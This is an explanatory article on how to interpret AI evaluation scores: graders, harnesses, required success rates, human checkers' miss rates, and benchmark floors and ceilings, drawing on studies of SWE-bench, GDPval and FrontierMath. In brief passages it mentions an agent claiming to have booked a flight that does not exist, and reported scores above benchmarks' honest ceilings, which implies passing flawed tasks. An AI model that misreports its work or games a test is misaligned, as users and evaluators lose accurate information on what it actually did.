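# How to read an AI evaluation score when deciding whether to trust the system

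## What a score is and what it means to trust a system

In an AI evaluation, testers give an artificial intelligence system a set of tasks, apply a scoring rule to its output and report the result, usually as a percentage. Companies publish these scores when they release a new model, and buyers use them to choose between products. Regulators have begun to use them too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies critical of these tests and lists several provisions of the European Union's AI Act that depend on such tests, including the rules for deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk.

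Someone deciding whether to use an AI system for real work may find that it scored 50% on a test. Whether they should use it depends on what the 50% measures and what trusting the system would involve.

### How testers produce a score

Most scores come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In the definition that Eriksson and colleagues adopt, a community of researchers typically chooses the benchmark as a shared framework for comparing AI models. A test built to rank models can still help someone decide whether to rely on one of them, but researchers didn't design it for that purpose.

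*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and a criterion of success. A task may be a multiple-choice chemistry question or a request to fix a bug in a program. Testers run the model on each task through a harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and limits that determine what input the model receives, what it can do and when it has to stop. The score therefore depends on both the model and the harness.

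An attempt is one run of a model on a task. The same model can answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next. Some of this variation remains even when testers turn off the random choice between possible next words, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Testers therefore have to choose how many attempts to make and how to combine the results.

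A grader then marks each attempt. The grader may be a few lines of code, a second AI model that applies a written rubric, or a person. The score depends heavily on what the grader inspects. An AI agent (a system that works through many steps with tools) may finish with a message that it has booked a flight even if no reservation exists, so the grader should check the reservation database.

Finally the testers take an average. Let the benchmark have n tasks and let the system make k attempts at each. Write xᵢⱼ = 1 if attempt j at task i passes, and 0 if it fails. The usual score is then

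score = (1/n) × Σᵢ [ (1/k) × Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ]

With one attempt per task, the score is the number of passes divided by the number of tasks, so 100 passes on 200 tasks give 50%. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, observes that evaluators often report only this figure.

A fault at any stage can change the score substantially. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of scientific papers. A researcher at the company found that the grader rejected "96.12" where the answer key had "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that other tasks had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic had a motive to look for faults that lowered its own model's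 score, though the rounding example is hard to dispute. A grader can also apply its rule correctly and still reject a good solution. On a customer service test, Opus 4.5 failed a task after finding a loophole in an airline's policy that, by Anthropic's account, gave the customer a better solution than the one the test expected.

Even with faultless grading, the percentage is an average over tasks that somebody chose. Each task has the same weight, 1/n, whether it represents something a user meets every hour or once in a career. A different choice of tasks can change the score even if the system stays the same. The system that passed 100 of 200 tasks scored 50%. If the builders had left out 50 of the tasks it passed, it would have passed 50 of 150, or 33%. If they had instead added 200 easy tasks that it also passed, it would have passed 300 of 400, or 75%.

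### Trust as reliance

Research on trust in machines predates language models, and much of it concerned autopilots and industrial controllers. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to harm. Reliance is the corresponding behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot engaged. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it, since an operator may trust a controller and still have no time to switch it on. *Trust Us*, an analysis of the two definitions of trust that AI researchers cite most often, adds a step between trust and reliance, in which the person weighs their trust against the perceived risk and forms an intention to rely on the system or not.

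Because a decision concerns behaviour, trusting a system here means relying on it, that is, acting on its output in a stated use and with a stated amount of checking. The use and the amount of checking can each change whether a score justifies trust. In an example from *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a physician who accepts a medical AI's predictions has delegated the prediction to it. A physician who examines the scan before consulting the system relies on it much less, and a wrong prediction is less likely to reach the patient, so a score might justify this second arrangement but not the first.

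People can misuse a machine by relying on it for more than it can do, or disuse it by rejecting help it could give. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. As an example of disuse, they cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and put the benefits at risk. A reader who dismisses every system with a middling score therefore avoids misuse but risks disuse. Lee and See add that people should trust particular functions and modes of a machine, because it may do one thing well and another badly. An average score over many tasks gives little help in deciding which functions to trust.

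In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) use the word "contract" for what a user relies on a system to do. They argue that all trust in AI is trust in some contract, and that any discussion of trust has to make the contract explicit. A contract might be that a model answers correctly on a certain kind of input, or that it does not discriminate by race. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can maintain that contract. A person trusts the model with respect to the contract if they see it as trustworthy in this sense and accept being vulnerable to its actions.

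A user can therefore trust an untrustworthy model or distrust a trustworthy one, because trust depends on the user's attitude, while trustworthiness depends on the model's capability. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of users who trust a model because its interface looks polished. If the model's predictions got worse but the interface stayed the same, their trust would not change. Jacovi and colleagues call such trust unwarranted. Trust is warranted when it would change if the model's actual capability changed. A test score is one way to connect trust to capability, because a worse model should score worse, but the strength of that connection depends on the quality of the test. Jacovi and colleagues accordingly require both the model and the evaluation to be trustworthy when trust rests on test results.

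The narrower word "reliance" is enough for deciding whether to act on an output, though they would object to it. They reserve "reliance" for things without apparent intent, such as a stool that one expects to hold one's weight, and say "trust" fits AI models better because people attribute intentions to them. That is a fair point about users' psychology, which a score does not measure.

The same paper describes a case very close to the present one. A model sorts inputs into two classes with 50% accuracy, no better than chance. From that figure alone, one would conclude that nobody can trust it to be correct. But suppose an explanation of the model's behaviour reveals a pattern in its errors. A credit-scoring model, for example, might be right more often about some groups of applicants than about others. The user then has grounds to rely on the model for the groups it judges more accurately,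 even though its overall accuracy is the same. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether the user can tell its correct cases from its incorrect ones, not on its general performance. This seems too strong, since a user who cannot tell them apart still has good reason to prefer 99% accuracy to 50%. The case does show, however, that two models with the same accuracy can deserve different amounts of reliance.

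People can also draw different conclusions from the same score. Reuel (2025), in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, discusses the 87% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.5 on GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Anthropic offers the score as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. One user might infer from it that the model can write a research paper, and another that it can help with school homework. Reuel doubts even Anthropic's claim, because multiple-choice questions in three subjects do not necessarily test reasoning. Her doubt concerns construct validity, the degree to which a score supports a claim about an ability.

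### One score, five systems

Suppose testers run a system once on each of 200 tasks and the grader passes 100, so the score is 50%. At least five quite different systems could get this score.

- The guesser. Every task offers two options, and the system picks one at random whatever the question. A user would want to know the floor of the scale, here the score that a coin would earn.
- The faultless system on a broken test. Half of the tasks have a wrong answer key, a missing file or some other defect that makes them impossible to pass, and the system solves every sound one. Here the user needs the ceiling, the score of a system that makes no mistakes, and would do well to ask whether anybody has ever passed the other 100 tasks.
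- The specialist. It solves one half of the tasks every time and the other half never. The user's questions are what separates the two halves, and on which side the planned work falls.
- The erratic system. On each of the 200 tasks it succeeds about half of the time, so a second run would again yield roughly 100 passes, but on a different selection of tasks. Whether this is tolerable depends on how cheaply the user can recognise a good result, and on what a failed attempt costs before the next one.
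- The specialist with a warning light. This system solves the same half as the specialist and also labels each answer "sure" or "unsure", and the labels match the results. The scoring rule ignores the labels, so the score is still 50%. Its user would ask whether the labels remain accurate on new work, and how much of that work would come back "unsure".

A list of the 200 passes and failures from a single run may look much the same for the guesser, the specialist and the erratic system. Real models differ in similar but milder ways. NIST describes a group of language models that averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of reasoning tasks, one made up of word problems about small tables of data and the other of judgements on whether a logical argument is valid. When a question was repeated, the models were more consistent on the table problems than on the logic problems, but their performance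 on the table problems varied more from one question to another. The International Network calls mean accuracy insufficient on its own and asks evaluators to keep full logs of inputs and outputs, without which nobody could look for such patterns later.

### Why half marks are a poor guide

Many readers will judge the score as they would a school mark. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) makes a similar comparison, describing benchmarks as "standardized tests" for AI. In many schools, half marks are a pass or close to it. But an examination board knows the syllabus and the candidates' schooling when it sets a pass mark, and teachers know from long experience what a pupil with half marks can do.

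Benchmark builders usually try to make their tests hard for current models, because a test that every model passes cannot rank them. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to a well-known knowledge test, left out 5,886 of the old questions because most of a group of eight models answered them correctly, according to Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*. A score of 50% on a test filtered this way can be impressive. Anthropic likewise advises developers to start a test of new capabilities at a low pass rate, but to expect nearly 100% on a regression test, which checks that a system still does what it used to do. A score of 50% may be encouraging on the first, but on the second it means that something has broken.

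How good a given score is also changes over time. Anthropic reports that language models went from 40% to above 80% in one year on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, so 50% would have looked respectable at the start of that year and weak by the end. The International Network recommends a baseline, such as people's performance on the same tasks, so that readers can tell whether even 10% is strong or poor.

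A user also cannot assume that a model scoring 50% has mastered the simple half of the subject, as a teacher usually can with a pupil. NIST estimated how hard the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, were for 22 language models, and found only a weak relationship with the difficulty that the question writers had assigned. Models and people may find different things hard, or the writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for people. NIST leaves both explanations open, and the assumption is unsafe under either. No examiner has set a pass mark for the user's own work, so the user has to set one based on what a success is worth, how much harm an error would do, and what they would do without the system.

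## How high a success rate the use requires

A user can turn those considerations into a required success rate, the lowest success rate at which relying on the system beats the alternative in a given use. The user should set this rate before looking at the score, because someone who already knows that the system got 50% will be tempted to pick figures for which 50% is enough. Below, p is the system's true success rate on the user's own work, which a benchmark score may or may not estimate well.

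### When nobody checks the output

Suppose that the user acts on every output without checking it. A success is worth V, an error costs L, and doing without the system is worth nothing. On average each task then brings in pV − (1 − p)L, which is positive when

p > L / (V + L)

The required success rate depends only on the ratio of L, the loss from a failure, to V, the value of a success. A salesperson might use a system to pick companies to call, where a good suggestion brings £20 of profit and a bad one wastes £20 of working time. Here L = V, so the required success rate is 50%. Another system might file invoices, saving £2 each time it files one correctly and causing £98 of work each time it files one wrongly. Then L = 49V, and the required success rate is 49/50, or 98%. If that system were right half of the time, it would lose its owner an average of £48 per invoice.

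Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave the same figure in January 2026, saying that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. He was warning against a misreading of METR's "50% time horizon", which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half of the time. A horizon of some number of hours, he said, does not mean that people can hand over every shorter task. He gave no derivation, but by the formula above, 98% is the right bar when an error does 49 times as much harm as a success does good, which is not an extreme ratio for a payment to the wrong account. He limited the remark to tasks that are "reliability-critical and poorly verifiable", meaning that L is high and nobody can easily check the output, so his 98% is not a requirement for automation in general.

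Some industries require far higher success rates. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and an industrial safety standard that requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. The paper also points out that autonomy makes AI agents useful but makes their failures serious, so the required success rate tends to rise as users hand over more of the work.

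The alternative to the system is seldom worth exactly nothing. Suppose that a person could do the task instead, with success rate q and at a cost of c per task. The system is then the better choice when

p > q − c / (V + L)

Suppose V and L are both £50, and a person who succeeds 90% of the time costs £20 per task. The required success rate is then 0.9 − 0.2, or 70%, compared with the 50% that the simpler formula gives. If the person costs £50 per task, the required rate falls to 40%. So a system that is not worth using for a firm with good, cheap staff can be worth using for someone who would have to pay a lot for help.

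L is an average over errors of very different kinds, and a rare kind can account for most of it. If 99 errors in 100 cost £10 and the other costs £10,000, the average is about £110. A user who has seen only a few dozen errors may well have seen none of the expensive ones, and would then estimate L at £10.

### When somebody checks first

Checking changes the calculation completely. Let H be the time a person needs to do the task alone and R the time they need to check the system's output, and ignore the time the system itself takes. The person checks every output, keeps the good ones and does the rest by hand. If they never misjudge an output, a task takes them R + (1 − p)H on average. This is less than H when

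p > R / H

With p = 0.5 and H = 60 minutes, a ten-minute check reduces the average time to 10 + 30 = 40 minutes, a saving of a third. With a 40-minute check, the average is 70 minutes, so the person would do better without the system. To break even, the system needs a success rate of 17% with the ten-minute check and 67% with the 40-minute check. L doesn't affect these results because a perfect checker catches every error.

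OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a calculation of this kind for professional work in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs. On 220 of these tasks, other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. The expert took 404 minutes on average and the reviewer 109, so R/H is 27%. The models' own working time, under five minutes, hardly changes this. In wages, the figures were $361 and $86, a ratio of 24%.

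GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons. By the paper's estimate, an expert who tried GPT-4o first and redid the failures would have worked at 0.87 times their unaided speed. With o4-mini, which won 29.1%, the speed would have been 1.02 times the unaided speed, just past break-even. With GPT-5, which won 39.0%, it would have been 1.12 times. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than the expert did, but reviewing that work and redoing the failures took up nearly all of the time saved.

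These speeds are calculated from averages. For GPT-5, 404 / (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) is 1.12. Multiplying averages overstates the speeds. Patwardhan and colleagues report that win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell as tasks got longer, so the models failed more often on the tasks that take longest to redo.

The calculation also puts the models at a disadvantage by counting an output as a failure whenever the reviewer did not prefer it to the human's. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing outputs, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of ratings they judged the output better than the human's. A user who needs only acceptable work would therefore redo less of it. However, the experts rated about 3% of the losing outputs catastrophic, a category that includes errors such as a wrong diagnosis, and the calculation leaves out the damage from such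 mistakes. OpenAI has since replaced all of these models, so the speeds are out of date. The break-even point depends on people's time, so a better model changes it only if its work takes more or less time to check.

A user can also let the system try again after a failure. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and the user keeps trying until one does, a task takes R/p on average. With the ten-minute check and p = 0.5, that is 20 minutes, half the average for a single attempt. Under these assumptions, GPT-5's factor in GDPval rises from 1.12 to 1.39, while GPT-4o's falls from 0.87 to 0.46. The break-even point is still p = R/H, because R/p is less than H exactly when p is greater than R/H.

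The assumption suits the erratic system described earlier but not the specialist, which will fail again on any task it has failed once. Suppose the user allows two attempts and then does the task by hand. The average time per task is 30 minutes with the erratic system and 45 with the specialist, and the specialist's time is worse than the 40 minutes from allowing only one attempt. Real users may do somewhat better than this on a second attempt, since they can correct their instructions, as Patwardhan and colleagues note.

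H may not stay fixed either. Kwa at METR expects that an AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more labour. Halving the failures would then save less than half the repair time.

Short tasks are often poor candidates for this arrangement, because reading a draft can take nearly as long as writing one. For example, a Dartmouth College team studied replies to patients' messages by analysing 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). The AI drafts often missed clinical context and could in some cases add editing work, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026). At a New York health system, 75 professionals used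 19.4% of the AI drafts they received, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). If a used draft counts as a success, reading a draft has to take less than about a fifth of the time needed to write a reply for the drafts to save time. The New York system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that staff left unanswered, which gave staff more drafts to review.

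### Errors that the checker misses

All of this assumes a perfect checker. Suppose instead that the checker misses a share m of the errors, while still accepting every correct output. They accept p correct outputs and (1 − p)m wrong ones, so wrong outputs make up

(1 − p)m / (p + (1 − p)m)

of everything they accept. At p = 0.5 and m = 0.1 this is 0.05/0.55, or 9%. A checker who catches nine errors in ten still passes on one wrong result in every eleven.

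An error that the checker misses does its full harm, so the calculation must include L again. Accepting what the checker approves is worthwhile only if pV > (1 − p)mL. At p = 0.5, m must therefore be below V/L. For the invoices, where L = 49V, that limit means the checker can miss no more than about 2% of the errors.

With H = 60, R = 10, p = 0.5 and m = 0.1, a task takes 37 minutes on average. That is three minutes less than with a perfect checker, because some failures go unrepaired, but one task in 20 ends in an undetected error. If such an error adds more than 460 minutes (nearly eight hours) of later work, the person would save time by doing the task alone, assuming they would make no errors.

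Experiments suggest that m is often well above 0.1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, and cites evidence of it in medical diagnosis and other AI-assisted decisions. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

In one large experiment, the share of errors people caught depended heavily on the kind of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The participants believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them by hand, and four of the seven that counted towards the results were wrong. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, about 77% of figures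 from the wrong year or the wrong category, and 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules about which emissions count.

A bonus for the most accurate checkers did not help, and people with a favourable view of AI missed more errors. Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy barely changed. This suggests that reviewers catch fewer errors when they are also expected to fix them.

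Even professionals can miss errors in AI output. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors (PCMed Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*). According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians did not adequately address the errors, and 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts were sent unedited. Medical Economics reports that 19 of the 20 sent at least one reply containing an error, and three-quarters of the physicians had called the drafts safe.

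Experience partly protects people from a system's wrong suggestions. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The product had not been deployed, and radiologists might trust one in actual use more or less than they trusted this one after ten correct suggestions.

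Training in the use of AI doesn't guarantee that people will catch its errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from Pakistan with physicians who had completed a course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians with 20 hours of training each worked on six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. About 70% did so. Physicians whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those who received sound advice.

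People may keep trusting a system that is right only half of the time, even after they learn which of its answers were wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using reasoning questions that had two possible answers. Each participant discussed five questions with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer always, half of the time or never, depending on the group. In the first experiment, the participants were students, who learned the correct answer after each conversation. When the model that had been right half of the time argued for a false answer in the fifth conversation, it still persuaded the student in 71% of cases.

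That figure comes from only 21 students. The student had also felt unsure about the fifth question, and the model was trying to persuade, so ordinary use should produce smaller effects. The comparison between conditions is more informative. Across the experiments, people who learned the correct answers followed a reliable adviser 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. People without that feedback followed the always-wrong adviser 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. Users who never find out which outputs were wrong therefore can't count on experience to make them better at checking.

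Sometimes the checker knows less than the system. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues collected answers from over 420 people and from the model GPT-5-mini to questions on general knowledge, long documents, detecting deception and other topics. The model was wrong on about 31% of the items, but the items that it got wrong and people got right made up only 8.9% of the total. On the questions where the model was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers with explanations raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of that gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

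A second AI system can do the checking instead. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran frontier models and two commercial review tools on them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together, the systems caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

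The table shows the formula's results for several of these miss rates at p = 0.5. These results are calculated rather than observed, because the experiments had error rates other than 50%, and people may check differently when errors are rarer or more common.

| Checker and error | Source | Errors missed | Wrong share of accepted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, swapped digits | Beck and colleagues | 18% | 15% |
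| Online workers, misapplied rules | Beck and colleagues | 69% | 41% |
| Physicians, drafted replies | Biro and colleagues, via Epocrates | 65–75% | 39–43% |
| Best single AI reviewer | Litvak | 29% | 22% |
| All AI reviewers pooled | Litvak | 7% | 7% |

The last row is probably too favorable, because Litvak did not measure false alarms, and a pool of reviewers combines everyone's false alarms as well as the errors they catch. People also raise false alarms. In the emissions experiment, only 21% of participants accepted one of the correct figures, which looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction between two ways of counting. Each correct output that a checker rejects adds another H. If the checker in the 60-minute example rejected a fifth of the correct outputs, the average task would take six minutes longer.

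### Chains of steps

Many uses string several outputs together and need all of them to be right. If ten steps each succeed 95% of the time, independently of each other, the whole chain succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). For the chain to succeed 98% of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.8% of the time.

Independence here means that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the others. Steps often aren't independent. A system that misreads the instructions may get all ten steps wrong in one run and none wrong in the next, and when failures cluster like this, the chain succeeds more than 60% of the time. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the chain's success rate can be anywhere from 50%, when no two failures fall in the same run, to 95%, when all the failures fall in the same runs.

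The steps may also be harder in the chain than they were alone. A later step may have to work from a long record of earlier ones, which can lower its success rate below the 95% it achieved on a clean start. The chain's success rate depends on how often each step succeeds after all the previous ones have succeeded, and the surest way to measure this is to run the whole chain. But a system that detects and corrects its own mistakes can succeed more often than you would expect from multiplying the steps' individual success rates.

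Checking the work after each step makes the whole run much more likely to succeed. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and a reviewer catches and corrects 90% of the errors, the success rate per step rises to 99.5%. Ten independent steps then all succeed 95% of the time, but each run requires ten checks.

A score for whole tasks already reflects failures at the steps within each task, so a user doesn't need to multiply it for each step. But if a user needs three such tasks in a row to succeed, and the system has an independent one-in-two chance of passing each, all three will succeed one time in eight.

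### Uses for a system that is right half of the time

A true success rate of 50% is more than enough when a quick check can show whether an answer is right. Suppose a programmer has a bug that would take an hour to fix, and automated tests that run in two minutes. If any fix that passes the tests is correct, the required success rate is 2/60, or about 3%. Similarly, someone trying to remember a novel's title will usually recognise it on sight, and loses only a few seconds on each wrong suggestion.

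A low success rate is also enough when failures do no harm, as with a list of possible names for a product, or when the benefit of one success outweighs the losses from many failures. If the benefit of a success is nine times the loss from a failure, the required rate is 10% when nobody checks the output. When the user can make many attempts and recognise the good ones, a system that succeeds half of the time on each task will almost always produce a good one eventually. A specialist that can do only half of the tasks will still fail on the others, however many attempts the user makes.

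The same success rate is too low for acting on unchecked output wherever an error does more harm than a success does good, unless the alternative is worse. A patient who asks whether a symptom can wait until Monday is usually in this position, because they can't judge the answer and false reassurance could do far more harm than correct reassurance does good. The rate is also too low for work that takes more than half as long to check as to do, and for work where the checker would miss the likely errors.

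A user who finds that the required rate is above 50% can sometimes lower it instead of switching to a better model, because R and m depend on how the work is arranged. Asking the system to show where each figure came from, or using an automated test, may lower the required rate by more than a new model would raise the success rate.

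## The real floor and ceiling of the scale

A user who has set a required success rate can't yet compare it with a score of 50%, because the floor of the test (the guesser's score) may be well above 0% and its ceiling (the faultless system's score) well below 100%. With a floor g and a ceiling c, a score s lies this far up the usable part of the scale:

(s − g) / (c − g)

The result is 0 at the floor and 1 at the ceiling. For s = 0.50 it depends heavily on the test:

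- If every question offers two options, g = 0.50 and c = 1, so the result is 0. A coin would have done as well.
- If every question offers four options, g = 0.25 and c = 1, so the result is 0.25/0.75, or 0.33.
- If the answers are open, guessing earns nothing and g = 0. If 40% of the tasks also have flaws that make them impossible to pass, c = 0.60 and the result is 0.50/0.60, or 0.83.

Suppose that a system can answer a share k of multiple-choice questions without guessing, and guesses the rest with a chance g of being right. Its score is s = k + (1 − k)g, which gives the formula k = (s − g)/(1 − g). If it scores 100 on 200 questions with four options, it would have answered about 67 without guessing and guessed about 33 of the other 133 correctly. But a system could also score 100 by ruling out two wrong options on every question and guessing between the other two, and such a system might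 never succeed on work that comes without options.

The number of options gives only a first estimate of the floor. If 90% of the emails in a spam test are harmless, a program that calls every email harmless scores 90%. Land and Bikel (2026) note in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that the floor can also be lower than the number of options suggests, when one wrong option attracts most models.

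A safer way to find the floor is to give the test to something that lacks the ability in question. Anthropic did roughly this with BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, to see how many answers its model Claude Mythos Preview had memorised. The model scored 86.9% with search tools and 24.0% with no tools and no reasoning before the answer. For a user who cares about search skill, 24% is a better floor than zero.

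### Four meanings of "ceiling"

People use "ceiling" to mean the scale's nominal maximum, the score a faultless system would get, the performance of human experts, or the level a particular use requires. Only the faultless system's score belongs in the formula as c.

These four scores can differ widely. Suppose that 120 of 200 open-answer tasks are sound and nobody can pass the other 80. The nominal maximum is 100%, but a faultless system scores 60%. Human experts who fail a quarter of the sound tasks score 45%. The owner of the invoice system described earlier needs 98%. A system that scores 50% has done better than the experts and solved 83% of the sound tasks, but it is still not good enough to file invoices unchecked.

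Expert performance can also fall at an unexpected point on the scale. In OpenAI's GDPval comparisons, graders chose between a model's work and a professional's, so a model as good as the professionals would score about 50%, measured by wins and leaving ties aside.

An evaluation can't show that a system meets the required level if that level is higher than a faultless system's score. If one task in twenty is flawed, the best honest score is 95%, so no raw score can show that a system is right 98% of the time. Someone would first have to find and remove the flawed tasks.

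### What lowers the ceiling

Flawed tasks can survive careful checking, as they did in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software repairs. Each task comes from a problem reported to an open-source project. The model gets the report and the code, and it must write a fix that passes hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 such tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 that seemed sound.

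In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3, an older model, had not solved consistently in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found that at least 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82, had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

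In about 49 of these, the tests required details that the task description didn't specify. One test looks for a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions, so a correct fix with a different name fails. In about 26 others, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description at all. For example, one description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

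The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with. Applying it to the whole benchmark would count nearly 300 tasks as flawed, most of which o3 solved repeatedly. The 82 tasks known to be flawed are 16% of the 500, more than the 5–10% that the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, while engineers who reviewed the same suspect tasks judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

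Math problems have cleaner answers than software tasks, but their answer keys can still be wrong. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, it reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* that the full review had addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

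The table shows how these flaws would affect a score of 50% if nobody could pass a flawed task honestly. All three tests have open-ended answers, so the table uses a floor of zero.

| Test | Source | Flawed tasks | Implied ceiling | Rescaled score for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | about 82 of 500 | 84% | 0.60 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | about 30% of 731 | 70% | 0.71 |
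| FrontierMath, first version | Epoch AI | 147 of 350 | 58% | 0.86 |

These ceilings are rough and probably too low, because a system can still pass some flawed tasks. In 4.1% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks by the agents' count, and 9.4% by the engineers', the main fault was a test so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Such tasks raise the floor without lowering the ceiling, so leaving them out of the flawed total raises the estimated ceiling to about 77% on the agents' count and 75% on the engineers'.

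How much a correction to a test matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's announcements, reports that the correction raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar. Someone choosing between two models would therefore have lost little by using the old version, but someone asking whether a model could solve most problems of this kind might have got the wrong answer.

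The harness can lower the ceiling as well. Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% when Anthropic ran it on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. It scored 92.1% when Anthropic ran it on a version with some ambiguous tasks repaired and extended the time limits to four hours. Because Anthropic made both changes together, these figures don't show how much of the difference came from the time limits. The second score is the better guide for a user whose work has no such deadline, though the first may be more useful to someone who needs a quick result.

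Finally, the usual way to make a test harder also tends to lower its ceiling. Builders often keep the tasks that current models fail, but a model can also fail a task because the answer key is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. People who independently relabelled its 50,000 validation images found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 of Guo's image classifiers got wrong, 61% were mislabelled, leaving aside a few unclear cases. A program that recognised every object perfectly could therefore score at most about 39% on a test made from those images.

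People can limit the damage by checking the selected items. ImageNet-A, a published set of hard photographs, started with images that one classifier got wrong. Annotators then kept only the clear pictures of single objects. Guo estimates that about 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself.

### Scores above the ceiling

If 82 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are impossible to pass honestly, the highest score a model can honestly get is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, averaged over five runs, which is about 470 tasks. Even if the model passed every other task, it must have passed at least about 50 of the 82 flawed ones. The top score on SWE-Bench Pro, 80.3%, is also above every estimate of that test's ceiling.

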